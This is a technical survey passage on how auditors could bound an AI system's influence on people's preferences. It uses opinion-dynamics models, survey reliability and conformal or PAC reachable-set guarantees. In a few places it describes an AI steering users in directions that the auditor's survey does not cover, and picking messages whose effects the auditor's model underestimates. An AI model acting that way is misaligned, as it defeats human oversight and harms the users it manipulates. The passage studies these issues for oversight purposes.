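People often say things they don't privately believe. In *Inferring Private Network Structure from Public Opinions in Two Layer Opinion Dynamics*, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recall Solomon Asch's experiments on judging the length of lines, in which some participants publicly gave the majority's answer even though they thought it was wrong. In their model, each person has a private opinion and a stated one. The private opinion depends on its previous value, its initial value and what others say. The stated opinion, which is the only one recorded, is a compromise between the private one and what people are saying.

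Wu and colleagues give a two-person example, with opinions on a scale that includes negative values, in which two different networks produce identical statements forever. The first person's private opinion moves away from whatever the second person says in one network, with weight −0.15, and towards it in the other, with weight 0.18. That private opinion starts at 0.21 in one case and 0.15 in the other.

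The two networks imply different bounds on influence. Suppose an AI could hold the second person's statements at any value between −1 and 1. The first person's private opinion could then settle between 0.008 and 0.342 in the first network, and between −0.195 and 0.405 in the second, a range nearly twice as wide. The first person's statements would still be the same in both networks, whatever the AI said. If researchers recorded only statements, even an experiment that varied the AI's messages from this starting point could not show which bound was right.

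Such exact ties are rare. Wu and colleagues prove that one noise-free record rules out the alternative for almost every combination of starting opinions, provided everyone keeps some attachment to their first private opinion and the record is rich enough to determine how statements evolve. But near-ties are common enough to matter when measurements are noisy. If the first person's opening statement in the example changes by 0.2, the two networks' predictions differ by only 0.025 at the second update.

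In simulated networks of 50 people, noise equal to 0.05% of the spread in statements led to a median error of about 3% in the estimated weights. At 1% noise, which is less than in any survey of human opinion, the error was about 35%, although the method still got the direction of most influences right.

Jadbabaie, Makur and colleagues (2021), in *Inference in Opinion Dynamics under Social Pressure*, study a simpler case in which private opinions never change and everyone hears everyone else. They prove that declared opinions are enough to estimate private ones as long as the population has no large majorities. So an auditor would be least sure of people's private opinions where one view dominates, which is also where people have the most reason to conform.

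Recommender systems raise the same problem in a more general form. In *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation*, Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) split a user's preferences into a stable part and a part that varies with hidden circumstances. They prove that without further restrictions, one can mix the two parts, adjust the rest of the model to compensate, and still predict the same distribution of interactions for every user context. They call models with identical predictions observationally equivalent, and no amount of data can tell such models apart.

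If the AI's own behavior is one of the circumstances, an auditor who relies on such a model cannot tell which preferences the AI could move. Wang and colleagues show that the part that varies becomes identifiable under three conditions:

- The observed context varies enough. With three hidden factors described by two parameters each, it must take at least seven values that change those parameters in independent ways.
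- The model has the right form, including the type of probability distribution, the degree of the polynomial that links preferences and the order in which they affect one another.
- Different preferences always produce different item scores, and people's choices reveal those scores up to a constant for each user.

Even then, the data determine each hidden preference only up to relabeling and a one-to-one change of scale. Because that change can stretch or reverse the scale, an auditor could learn that a preference had moved, but not in which direction or whether it had moved by more than 0.2. A numerical limit on movement therefore needs an outside reference, such as choice probabilities on a fixed menu.

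The resulting recommender ranked first on all twelve measures of how well it coped with changed conditions, across one synthetic and two real datasets. These results are evidence about prediction, but Wang and colleagues tested the conditions for recovering hidden preferences only in controlled studies with data they had set up themselves.

*Debiased Model-based Interactive Recommendation* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gets a similar guarantee by using changes in a user's social network as extra information. The method estimates each preference state from the one before and assumes that the first is known, but the first state is what an auditor is trying to determine.

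### Surveys, clicks and considered preferences

An auditor could ask people what they want. Survey researchers judge such questions partly by test–retest reliability, the correlation between the answers the same people give on two occasions. If errors are independent and views don't change between the two occasions, the typical error in an answer to a question with reliability r is σ√(1 − r), where σ is the standard deviation of answers across people.

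If σ = 0.2 and r = 0.7, round numbers chosen for illustration, the typical error is 0.11, so an answer of 0.3 is compatible with a true opinion between about 0.09 and 0.51. For the anchored reader, the long-run interval widens to 0.06–0.64. Averaging four such answers would narrow the range for the starting opinion to roughly 0.2–0.4, as assumed at the start of this section.

A low correlation between two surveys of the same people does not show why their answers differ. A person may have misread the question, felt differently that day or changed their mind. Two surveys cannot separate these explanations, so Vaisey and Kiley used data from people interviewed three times. A question can also get consistent answers without measuring people's preferences, as when everyone gives the same socially acceptable answer both times.

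Behavior is no more accurate as a measure of preferences. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people put extra weight on immediate rewards. Someone may plan to wait for a larger reward when both options are far off, then take the smaller one when it becomes available. Clicks record many such choices, so they mostly reflect short-term wants and may reveal little about the plans and values that a limit on influence is meant to protect.

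Asking people about their preferences can also change their answers. People are more favorable to a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, though the odds are the same. They express different preferences when they choose between options than when they rate or price them, and the order of questions also affects their answers. After making a choice, people often value the chosen option more and the rejected one less. According to Kanwal and Tran, this happens most when the initial preference was weak or uncertain.

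In the model, a survey question belongs to the interaction structure m, so it is an input like any other. Comparison with a control group that answers the same questions cancels out the average effect of asking, provided the questions affect people equally with and without the AI. This condition may fail if, for example, answering a survey makes people commit to a view that is then harder for the AI to shift.

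The rank test assumes that a person has a starting state before anyone measures it. But someone with a weak preference may have no settled view on a question and form one in response to its wording, in which case there may be no starting state to recover. The auditor could instead treat every answer that reasonable wordings produce as a possible starting state. This would keep the bound valid but make it wider for the people whose views are easiest to form.

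### Probing

An AI or an auditor can choose inputs to learn more about a person. In *Safe Robot Planning Through Reachability Analysis of Human Behaviors*, Wang (2025) simulated a robot car at an intersection that makes small movements to test whether a human driver is paying attention. The car estimated the driver's state faster and more accurately than it could by watching alone, while keeping to its safety constraints.

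Testing how a person's preferences respond to influence often means changing them. To measure how strongly a reader responds to articles, a feed has to show one that differs from the reader's opinion and record how far the opinion moves. An article that moves nobody shows only that its weight is small. With the survey question above, the difference between one person's answers before and after has a typical error of about 0.15. Measuring that person's response to within a fifth would require moving them by about 0.77, which is most of the scale. A gentler probe can only measure an average over many people, which is a poor guide to how the most susceptible respond.

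Questions that don't persuade would be better probes, but a system needs a reason to ask them. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (Sattar, Jedra and colleagues, 2026) describes ratings as bilinear observations because they depend on the product of the hidden preference and the item shown, so what the system can learn depends on what it shows. In one example, one input reveals the state without moving it, another moves the state without revealing it, and the controller is penalized for using either. A controller that treats its estimate of the state as exact never uses the first input, so it keeps steering a state it never observes.

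For ordinary linear systems with random noise and quadratic costs, estimating the state and choosing the input can be treated as separate problems. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (2025) shows that this fails with bilinear observations, where the input that looks best for steering the system may reveal the least about its state. *Dual Control of Linear Systems from Bilinear Observations* (2026) presents a method that chooses inputs by considering both how well they steer the system and how much they reveal. A platform that used such a method would learn more about its users, which would help it keep their preferences stable or change them.

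### When the AI observes more than its auditor

A chatbot receives everything its user types, perhaps over months, while an auditor may have only a short survey and a sample of the logs. This gap does not invalidate a bound that covers every permitted sequence of inputs, because the AI must pick one of those sequences however much it knows.

The gap makes the bound looser. Suppose the rule is that the anchored reader must never pass 0.5. The AI has the exact value of x(0), 0.3, and can calculate that no feed could break the rule. The auditor knows only that x(0) lies between 0.2 and 0.4, so the auditor's upper limit is 0.55 and the system can't be certified. If the auditor used the midpoint, the limit would be 0.475 and the system would be certified, but a reader who started at 0.4 could still reach 0.55.

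Incomplete observation does more harm to predictions about what the AI will do. The people at 20° and 40° gave the same star ratings, so an auditor might treat them as one type. An AI with finer data, such as how long each person watched, could tell them apart and move only the person at 40° around to 180°. An AI under pressure to keep measured shifts small could also steer mostly in directions the auditor's survey doesn't cover. The rank test should use the auditor's C, and adding the AI's own logs to it would help. Adding the AI's estimates of its users' preferences would help less, because those estimates may come from just one of several models that fit the same behavior.

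Engineers have methods for checking reachability when they can see only part of a system. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021), in *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, trained neural networks to predict from noisy, incomplete measurements whether a system would enter an unsafe state. One version worked directly from the measurements, while the other first estimated the hidden states and tended to do better. Accuracy was above 99% for most of the six systems they tested.

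The training data came from simulations, which recorded the true state at every step and whether danger followed. An auditor of AI influence could simulate people too, but the simulation would rely on the auditor's assumed model of how people respond. For real people, no record pairs behavior with the true preference state, so the auditor can check an estimate only against the person's other behavior and answers.

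## Estimating reachable sets from data

An auditor who trusts no human response model can still record how the measured preferences of a sample of people change, and draw a set around their paths. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, state the guarantee that such a set can have:

with confidence at least 1 − δ, P(a new trajectory stays in the set at every step) ≥ 1 − α.

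Here α is the share of new trajectories allowed to leave the set, and δ is the chance that the actual share exceeds α because the sample was unrepresentative. Statisticians call this guarantee "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

The guarantee requires no assumptions about how people respond, but the sampled trajectories and the new one must be independent draws from the same distribution, which depends on the feed. Suppose a feed picks each article's position at random between 0 and 1. After ten articles, about 95% of unanchored news readers who start at 0.3 are between 0.31 and 0.55. An auditor who had observed many of these readers could correctly report roughly that interval, but a feed with only supportive articles would move every one of them to 0.756. The estimated set therefore describes outcomes under the policy that produced the data, rather than everything reachable with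 permitted inputs.

### How many people it takes

The simplest method gives each sampled person a score, such as the furthest their opinion ever moved from its starting point, and uses the largest score as the limit. This limit is too low only if everyone in the sample happened to come from the 1 − α of the population with the lowest scores. With n people, the probability of that is (1 − α)ⁿ, so the sample is large enough if

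(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

For α = δ = 0.05 the formula gives 58.4, so 59 people suffice. Lowering α to 0.01 raises the number to 299.

| Share allowed outside (α) | People needed, 95% confidence | People needed, 99.9% confidence | Allowed outside, per million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 135 | 50,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 688 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001% | about 3.0 million | about 6.9 million | 1 |

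Increasing confidence requires a much smaller increase in sample size than increasing coverage. Cutting δ to a fiftieth of its value little more than doubles the sample, while cutting α to a fiftieth multiplies it by about fifty. A platform with a million users could never get α down to one user in a million this way, because it would need a sample of three million users.

### Three ways to get the guarantee

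Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, compare scenario optimization, split conformal prediction and the holdout method.

In scenario optimization, the auditor chooses a family of shapes and finds the smallest member that contains all the sampled trajectories. The auditor may also discard the k most extreme ones to get a smaller set. If the problem is convex and the shape has d adjustable numbers, the guarantee holds when

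C(k+d−1, k) × Σ C(n, i) αⁱ(1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ, with the sum running from i = 0 to k + d − 1,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. A limit on the size of a shift has one adjustable number, and with no discards the condition reduces to the formula above. An interval with both ends taken from the data has two, and needs 93 people instead of 59.

Split conformal prediction uses part of the data to fix the shape of the set, then adjusts only its size using the scores of the remaining people, the calibration group. With 100 people in the calibration group and α = 0.05, the ordinary version uses the fifth-largest score as the threshold. This gives at least 95% coverage on average across possible calibration groups, but an auditor draws only one, and Huang and colleagues calculate that coverage falls below 95% in 43.6% of cases. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*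 (2024) explains that coverage varies across calibration groups according to a Beta distribution. Here, one group in twenty would leave more than 8.9% of people outside the set.

The remedy, which goes back to Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012), is to use a higher-ranked score. With the second-largest of 100 scores, coverage falls short in only 3.7% of calibrations. This makes the sets larger. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, the extra volume was 27% with 100 calibration trajectories and 3% with 5,000.

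In the holdout method, the auditor fixes the whole set, then tests it on new people and counts how many leave it. The upper bound on the true share who would leave is the largest share that would produce that many exits or fewer with probability at least δ. If three of 100 people leave the set and δ = 0.05, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than 7.6% of the population would leave it.

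Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025) show in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* that the error bound depends heavily on how the data are split between building the set and testing it. They used 3,000 simulated trajectories of an oscillator and set δ, the allowed probability that the bound fails, to one in a billion. When they held out half the trajectories for testing, the bound on the probability that a new trajectory falls outside the set was 1.8%, but it rose to 87.4% when they held out only ten.

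The holdout method works for a set from any source, including a theory the auditor doubts. An auditor could calculate the box for a network of anchored people and count how many leave it. The food-allocation experiment of Friedkin and colleagues was almost such a test, and eight of its 80 participants ended up outside the range that averaging allows. If the participants were independent, the 95% upper bound on the share outside the range would be about 17%. But they talked to one another in 23 groups, so the number of independent observations is closer to 23. Even if nobody in those groups had left the range, the bound would be 12%.

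### How the guarantees are related

Dietrich and colleagues prove that scenario optimization and split conformal prediction produce the same set when their settings match. Both methods discard the k highest scores and extend the set to the next highest. When there is only one adjustable number, the scenario condition is also the one Huang and colleagues use to choose their threshold.

The holdout method uses the same binomial calculation, but only the conformal method requires the auditor to fix an error rate before seeing the data. If the auditor instead sets that rate by the number of exits observed, the guarantee must hold for every possible number at once, so Dietrich and colleagues divide δ by n + 1. With three exits among 100 people, this raises the bound from 7.6% to 13.2%. In their test with 1,500 trajectories, the increase was smaller, from 2.26% to 2.80%.

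Dietrich and colleagues (2026) recommend the holdout method or scenario optimization for most reachability problems, and say that conformal prediction needs more data. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025), by contrast, describes the certificates from conformal prediction as state of the art. They disagree partly because they use the conformal method differently. Dietrich and colleagues wanted coverage within half a percentage point of 95%, which required 72,347 calibration samples at a δ of one in a billion. An auditor of AI influence only has to rule out coverage below 95%, and for that the formula for n gives 405 people at the same confidence.

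### Why a sample cannot give certainty

Some researchers have tried to turn these bounds into certain ones by enlarging the set. This requires a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how much the outcome can change when the starting state changes by one unit. Dietrich and colleagues (2025) show that even with a known L, a probability of at most ε of leaving the set still allows someone to end up as far as

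L ε^(1/d)

outside it, where d is the number of entries in the starting state and that state lies in a ball of radius 1. If ε is 1%, the distance is 0.01L for a single opinion but 0.63L for a state with ten entries. Ensuring that nobody gets more than 0.1L outside would take about 10ᵈ samples, or ten billion for ten entries.

Nobody knows L for people. Under biased assimilation it could be very large over a long horizon, because two people who start on either side of the 30° boundary can end up at opposite poles.

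### Separating the inputs from the errors

Huang and colleagues try to make the guarantee less dependent on the policy that produced the data. They use a fitted model to work out what the permitted inputs could do, and calibrate only what the model fails to predict. For people, the method would go as follows:

1. Fit a linear model, x(t+1) ≈ Ãx(t) + B̃u(t), to one group's trajectories by least squares.
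2. Propagate all permitted starting states and inputs through the model: S(t+1) = ÃS(t) + B̃U, where S(0) is the set of permitted starting states. The plus sign means adding every member of one set to every member of the other.
3. For each person in a second group, predict the whole path from their starting state and the inputs they received, with no corrections along the way. Divide the errors by their standard deviations at each step in the first group. The person's score is the largest error at any step, in any entry of the state.
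4. Choose the threshold q from the ranked scores, such as the largest of 59 or the second-largest of 100.
5. Widen each set from step 2 by q standard deviations in both directions for every entry.

Suppose the fitted model recovers the news reader's rule exactly. If the reader starts at 0.3, step 2 gives an interval from 0.105 to 0.756 after ten articles. If errors after ten articles have a standard deviation of 0.02 and q is 2.5, both invented for illustration, the final interval runs from 0.055 to 0.806. It therefore includes the result of an all-supportive feed, which would fall outside the interval based on random articles.

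Because each person has a single score, longer histories don't require more people. If an auditor instead calibrated fifty steps separately and divided α and δ equally among them, the number of people required would rise from 59 to 6,905. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) likewise reports that scoring by the largest error uses data noticeably more efficiently.

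### Coverage when the controller changes

The main experiment simulated a linear system with five state variables over five steps. Huang and colleagues used random inputs to generate 100 trajectories for fitting and 100 for calibration, then changed the starting states, the controller or both. They compared their method with two that calibrate directly on the states. One measures how far each trajectory strays from the model's sets in step 2, and the other ignores the model and draws boxes around past states. The target was 95% coverage:

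| Test conditions | Calibrating prediction errors | Calibrating distance from the model's sets | Boxes around past states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the data | 100.0% | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| Extreme starting states | 99.98% | 62.1% | 73.8% |
| New feedback controller | 100.0% | 97.0% | 83.0% |
| Extreme start, constant extreme input | 100.0% | 66.7% | 11.3% |

The last row most resembles a case where an auditor collects data on a varied feed, but users then see a feed that keeps pushing in one direction. In this row, the boxes around past states, the closest equivalent to simply watching users, contain barely a tenth of the trajectories. One method keeps its coverage, but its sets are about six times as large in volume.

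A prediction error has two parts, accumulated noise and the error of the model. If the noise doesn't depend on the inputs, it has the same distribution under every policy. If the model error also never exceeds ρ standard deviations for any permitted start and inputs, raising the threshold from q to q + 2ρ preserves the coverage guarantee under every policy. Huang and colleagues leave bounding ρ from data to future work.

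ρ is the main difficulty in applying the method to people. The simulated system was linear, so a linear model could fit it almost perfectly. Under biased assimilation, an item can push some people towards itself and others away, and no single linear model describes both. The method extends to nonlinear systems by fitting a separate local model at each step, and coverage in an experiment with this extension was 99.96%. But that system had no inputs, so the result doesn't show whether coverage would stay high under a different controller. The noise may also depend on the AI, since if it includes what friends say, a feed that influences the friends changes the noise too.

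The method can allow for measurement error if the auditor knows a bound that the error exceeds with probability at most α_v at each measurement. The guaranteed coverage then drops to 1 − α − (N + 1)α_v for a history of N steps. With α = 0.05, α_v = 0.01 and fifty steps, the guaranteed coverage is 44%. An auditor would struggle to justify any value of α_v for a survey, because true preferences are hidden.

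### One person's history is one observation

A chatbot trial with 59 people and 100 messages each yields 5,900 messages but only 59 independent histories. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) points out that an observation on a new person is not exchangeable with pooled observations on others, meaning that swapping them changes the joint distribution. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) discusses the same problem with repeated measurements.

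If one person in five is highly susceptible, a study of ten people has an 11% chance of including none of them. Collecting 600 messages from each person would not change that. If users influence one another, their histories are not independent either, and the sample size is the number of separate groups or networks rather than the number of people.

Predicting a current user's next response is a different task, for which the 2018 paper considers using that person's own past data. This works if the distribution of the person's responses stays the same. When the AI is shifting the person's preferences, that distribution changes, so early responses may be of little help in predicting later ones. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) covers an intermediate case, in which a few observations of the new person are available as well as data on others.

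To calibrate a limit on the AI's effect directly, the auditor would need each person's score relative to their own baseline. The auditor can estimate only the AI's average effect from a control group, and that isn't enough to rank individuals by how far the AI moved them.

### Who is left outside the set

A reachable set can have high average coverage and still miss a vulnerable group. Suppose 4% of users are highly susceptible and all of them leave the set, while only 1% of the others do. The overall share outside is just under 5%, so the set meets a 95% target even though it covers none of the highly susceptible users, who most need protection.

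People's responses to persuasion can be as uneven as this example assumes. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) sorted people into two clusters by their beliefs during multi-turn persuasion. The 44 people in one cluster ended an average of 0.039 closer to the persuader's position, and the 40 in the other ended 0.437 closer. The overall average of about 0.23 is far from both cluster averages. The people who moved furthest tended to move early and then drift partly back, so a reachable set calibrated only on final beliefs would miss their largest shifts.

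Vovk gives the example of a predictor with a 5% error rate that is wrong for 10% of men and no women. He proves that calibrating each group separately prevents this for groups named in advance. Each group then needs its own sample of 59 people. With ten groups, 95% confidence in all the guarantees at once requires 104 people per group, or 1,040 in total.

This can't be extended to individuals. Vovk proves that if people differ on a continuous characteristic, so that no exact value recurs, any method that guarantees coverage at every value must usually return infinitely wide intervals. On a bounded opinion scale, the corresponding set would usually be nearly the whole scale.

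Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, works out what average coverage does imply. Call a person's coverage the probability that someone with their characteristics stays in the set. For any share s, at least 1 − s of people have coverage of at least

1 − α/s.

With α = 0.05, at least 90% of people have coverage of 50% or more, but the formula gives no guarantee for the 5% with the lowest coverage. To guarantee that 99% of people have coverage of at least 90%, α must be 0.001, which requires 2,995 people at 95% confidence.

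Colombo also derives a bound that uses the variance of coverage between people. On four standard machine-learning datasets, none of which measured influence on people, the estimated variance was between 0.007 and 0.015. At those values, the coverage guaranteed to 90% of cases rises from 50% to between about 58% and 70%, before allowing for sampling error.

### Tests so far

Researchers have tested these methods on simulated physical systems and on human movement. In *Predicting Stochastic Human Forward Reachable Sets Based on Learned Human Behavior*, Shih (2019) had eight people each steer a simulated vehicle around another one in 50 scenes. In one version, the smallest of five nested reachable sets contained 75.2% of their trajectories and the second-largest 77.5%. Only the largest, which allowed every possible steering input, contained them all. These are observed shares, reported without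 a confidence level. Even if all eight people had always stayed inside a set fixed in advance, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that at most about 31% of the population would leave it.

*Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (Muthali, Shen and colleagues, 2023) predicted regions where the three vehicles nearest to a self-driving car would be. The regions were meant to contain all three vehicles at once 95% of the time, and did so 96.2% to 98.5% of the time on one set of real driving data. An earlier method without conformal calibration fell as low as 81.6%. But the average region grew from 39 square meters for predictions half a second ahead to 3,713 for predictions three seconds ahead. Guarantees about people may likewise become too loose to be useful over long horizons, even when they meet their coverage target.

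A few studies come closer to mental states. *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (2026) applies set-based methods to drivers of partly automated cars. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) fits a model of changing trust to pooled data from 16 people, fewer than the 59 needed for a 95% guarantee. Data on opinions are often even scarcer. *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations* (2026) notes that researchers typically have only a few samples of each person's opinion.

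No one seems to have published a test of a probabilistic reachable set for changing preferences. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) used film ratings, but treated each user-film pair as a separate data point and did not follow anyone's tastes over time. *Structured Learning of Compositional Sequential Interventions* (2024) may come closest, since it puts conformal intervals around a new user's future behavior after a sequence of interventions. However, its intervals cover behavior at one future time, while a limit on influence has to cover preferences throughout a person's history.

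## Guarantees when the AI adapts to the person

A probabilistic reachable set describes how people respond to the policy that produced the data, but platforms keep changing their policies, and the set itself may prompt a change. Suppose a study finds that 95% of readers stay within 0.10 of their baseline, and the agreed limit is 0.20. Because most readers are well within the limit, the platform might switch to a more engaging feed. Readers respond differently to the new feed, which is a policy-induced shift. Their paths now come from a different distribution than the paths in the study, so the two are not exchangeable and the 95% guarantee no longer holds.

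In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem because the safety margin determines the policy, the policy determines how people behave, and their behavior determines the margin.

A correctly calibrated margin can turn a safe policy into an unsafe one. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a system must keep a number x at zero or above. In the designers' model, positive inputs raise x, but in reality they lower it. The calibration data come from a policy that always applies an input of −0.3, under which x rises and stays safe. The 90th percentile of the model's error on these data is about 1.34. A controller designed to tolerate errors of that size applies large positive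 inputs as a precaution, which push x below zero from practically every starting point.

Something similar could happen with a chatbot that shows counterarguments to users who drift towards a conspiracy theory. If its designers assume that people move towards whatever they read, but these users respond with biased assimilation, the safeguard will push them further towards the theory.

### Optimization finds the model's errors

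Choosing among policies also biases the estimate of risk, even if people's responses don't change. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that picking the most aggressive policy that still looks safe favors policies whose risk has been underestimated. Suppose a platform compares 100 feeds, each of which actually moves the average reader by 0.10, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.02. The lowest estimate will be about 0.05 on average. Testing the chosen feed on new readers would correct this bias.

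Optimizing individual messages has the same effect on a human response model. Suppose messages that move people further also get more engagement, and the platform limits only the movement that the model predicts. The AI then does best with messages whose effects the model underestimates. If prediction errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, the worst underestimate among 1,000 messages will be about 0.065. So a model can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about the messages the AI sends.

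### Carrying a guarantee over to the next policy

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues (2025) designed their method for a vehicle among pedestrians whom it cannot control. A fixed predictor supplies an expected path for each pedestrian. The score of an actual path is its greatest distance from the expected one, and a radius is valid for a policy if it meets the PAC guarantee under that policy. For preferences, the expected path would be the person's baseline and the radius would be an influence bound. The method repeats these steps:

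1. Begin with a radius large enough to be valid for the first policy, and plan the best policy that is safe for every path within it.
2. Deploy the policy, record new paths, and take a high-ranked score q as the radius for this policy.
3. Bound how far the planned change of policy could alter anyone's path.
4. Add that amount to q, then plan and deploy the next policy with the enlarged radius.

Step 3 relies on a sensitivity constant β. If no single input changes by more than Δ, nobody's path may change by more than βΔ at any time. The new radius is therefore

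r_new = q + βΔ.

Suppose q is 0.10, β is 0.5, and each article in the new feed differs from its counterpart in the old one by at most 0.1. The new radius is 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. This β is close to the exact value for the unanchored news reader over seven articles, which is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 0.52. The technique is called adversarially robust conformal prediction because the larger radius covers the worst change of the stated size.

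There is still a circularity, because the platform needs the new radius to plan the new policy and the new policy to calculate Δ. One solution is to search for the smallest radius that is consistent with the policy it leads to. Another uses a second constant, L, which limits how much the best policy changes per unit change in the radius. With κ = βL, and provided κ is below 1,

r_new = (q + κr_old)/(1 + κ) if q ≤ r_old, and r_new = (q − κr_old)/(1 − κ) if q > r_old.

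In the example, the old radius is 0.35 and L is 0.5, so κ is 0.25. The formula gives (0.10 + 0.0875)/1.25, which is again 0.15.

The guarantee applies to each new policy before anyone has used it. But each round needs new people, and the approximation that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use to choose q requires at least 600 for 95% coverage with 95% confidence. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) uses the exact binomial calculation, which requires only 59. The guarantee also has a chance δ of failing in each round, so to be 95% confident in all of a year's weekly updates, a platform would need 136 new people per update with the exact calculation.

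### Convergence and simulations

The radius has settled when the policy planned for it produces the same radius again. In each round, the distance from this fixed point is multiplied by at most

2κ/(1 − κ),

plus an allowance for sampling error. The factor is below 1 only if κ is below 1/3. At κ = 0.25, the distance shrinks by at least a third per round, but at κ = 0.5 it could double. The safety guarantee for each round does not depend on convergence.

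In the first simulation, a car passed a pedestrian who moved away from it, but the predictor did not account for this reaction. Each round had 1,000 runs, and the target coverage was 90%. The radius shrank from its starting value to about 0.78, the car's route improved, and coverage stayed on target. Recalibrating each round without enlarging the radius gave coverage near zero in the early rounds, before it recovered. Calibrating only once gave a smaller radius of about 0.54, but coverage fell sharply.

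In the second simulation, a quadcopter flew among five others. The radius fell from 8 meters to about 1 meter within five updates, and coverage stayed above 90%. The researchers set κ to 0.6, so their convergence theorem did not apply, but the radius still settled. No method caused a collision, even those without a valid guarantee. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other quadcopters, which had also learned to avoid collisions and hardly changed their behavior. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about strong policy-induced shifts.

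### Recalibrating until nothing changes

A simpler approach is to recalibrate after every change and wait for the process to settle. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, prove that the process settles if the product of two constants is below 1. One limits how much the calibrated margin changes when behavior changes, and the other limits how much behavior changes when the margin does. In simulations with two or three agents, success rates were up to 9.6% higher than with other conformal methods. But the guarantee holds only at the fixed point, so it doesn't cover people who encounter the system before then.

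Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, run the early rounds in a simulator before the robot moves, so that people aren't exposed to them. The result is then only as reliable as the simulated humans, which for preferences means the human response model. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) instead keeps risk under control throughout the recalibration when predictions change the outcomes they predict. Its experiments are on credit default.

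Strong feedback can make a useful guarantee impossible. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, define sensitivity as the largest change in the probability of any event per unit change in the deployed predictor. If sensitivity can be 1 or more, no method can guarantee coverage at the fixed point for every such system, except by allowing every possible answer. Below 1, the data needed grows as 1/(1 − sensitivity)², so a sensitivity of 0.5 requires four times as much data as a sensitivity of 0, and 0.9 requires 100 times as much.

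Their proof compares two nearly identical populations. Suppose a platform publishes a forecast of the share of people who support a policy. In one population, actual support is always one point above the forecast, up to 99%. In the other, it is one point below, down to 1%. A forecast of 50% produces 51% and 49%, which are hard to tell apart with little data. But if the platform keeps updating its forecast to match the outcome, the first population ends at 99% and the second at 1%. More data would distinguish these two populations, but for any sample size, some smaller gap is too small to detect reliably.

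### Reweighting old data

Reweighting needs no sensitivity constant. Prinster and colleagues start with data from a policy known to be safe and weight each observation by how much more often the new policy would take the same action. The platform can calculate these ratios because it knows both policies. If the old feed showed supportive articles 10% of the time and the new one shows them 50% of the time, each supportive article in the data counts five times.

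The method also limits how far the new policy may depart from the old one. If no sequence of articles becomes more than twice as likely, the share of readers who leave the set can at most double, for example from 1% to 2%. This holds no matter how susceptible readers are, as long as the same articles affect them in the same way. But the ratios multiply over a long interaction, so if each of fifty choices can become 10% more likely, a whole sequence can become 117 times as likely. Reweighting also cannot be used to estimate the effects of messages that the old policy never sent.

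*Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) states the underlying condition that the new policy may change which inputs occur but not how outcomes follow from them. People could easily violate this condition. For example, a user who learns that a chatbot earns commission may respond differently to the same words.

*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows a similar failure in language models. Researchers calibrated models that answered questions alone, then let them read other models' answers. Social pressure changed how the models answered the same questions, so reweighting the questions could not restore the guarantee.

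### Adapting online

Online methods adjust the margin as errors occur. They can handle arbitrary changes in behavior, but as Huang, Ji and colleagues explain, they guarantee only that the average safety rate approaches its target over time. A feed could meet a 95% target over 1,000 days while failing on 50 consecutive days, which might be enough to change someone's views permanently.

*Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) also requires the policy to be "eventually safe", meaning that a large enough margin eventually brings the error rate back down. A robot can often meet this condition by slowing down. A feed may have no equivalent to slowing down, because under biased assimilation it can move someone so far that none of its items can bring them back.

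### Sensitivity is susceptibility

For preferences, β measures how susceptible people are, which the auditor doesn't know. For an anchored reader, β approaches, over time, the width of their long-run interval. An auditor who knew β could therefore bound the effect of every possible feed directly. The iterative method gives tighter limits for small policy changes, but it also requires knowing β.

The constant also varies greatly between response models:

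| Reader and feed | β over 10 articles | β over 50 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Anchored reader, articles fixed in advance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Unanchored reader, articles fixed in advance | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Unanchored reader, articles that follow the reader's opinion | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Biased assimilation with η = 0.1, items fixed in advance | 1.6 | 116 |

The last figure is large because small differences grow by up to 10% with each item. If a feed shows someone the same item fifty times, their preferences turn by 63° if the item starts at 89° to them, but not at all if it starts at 90°.

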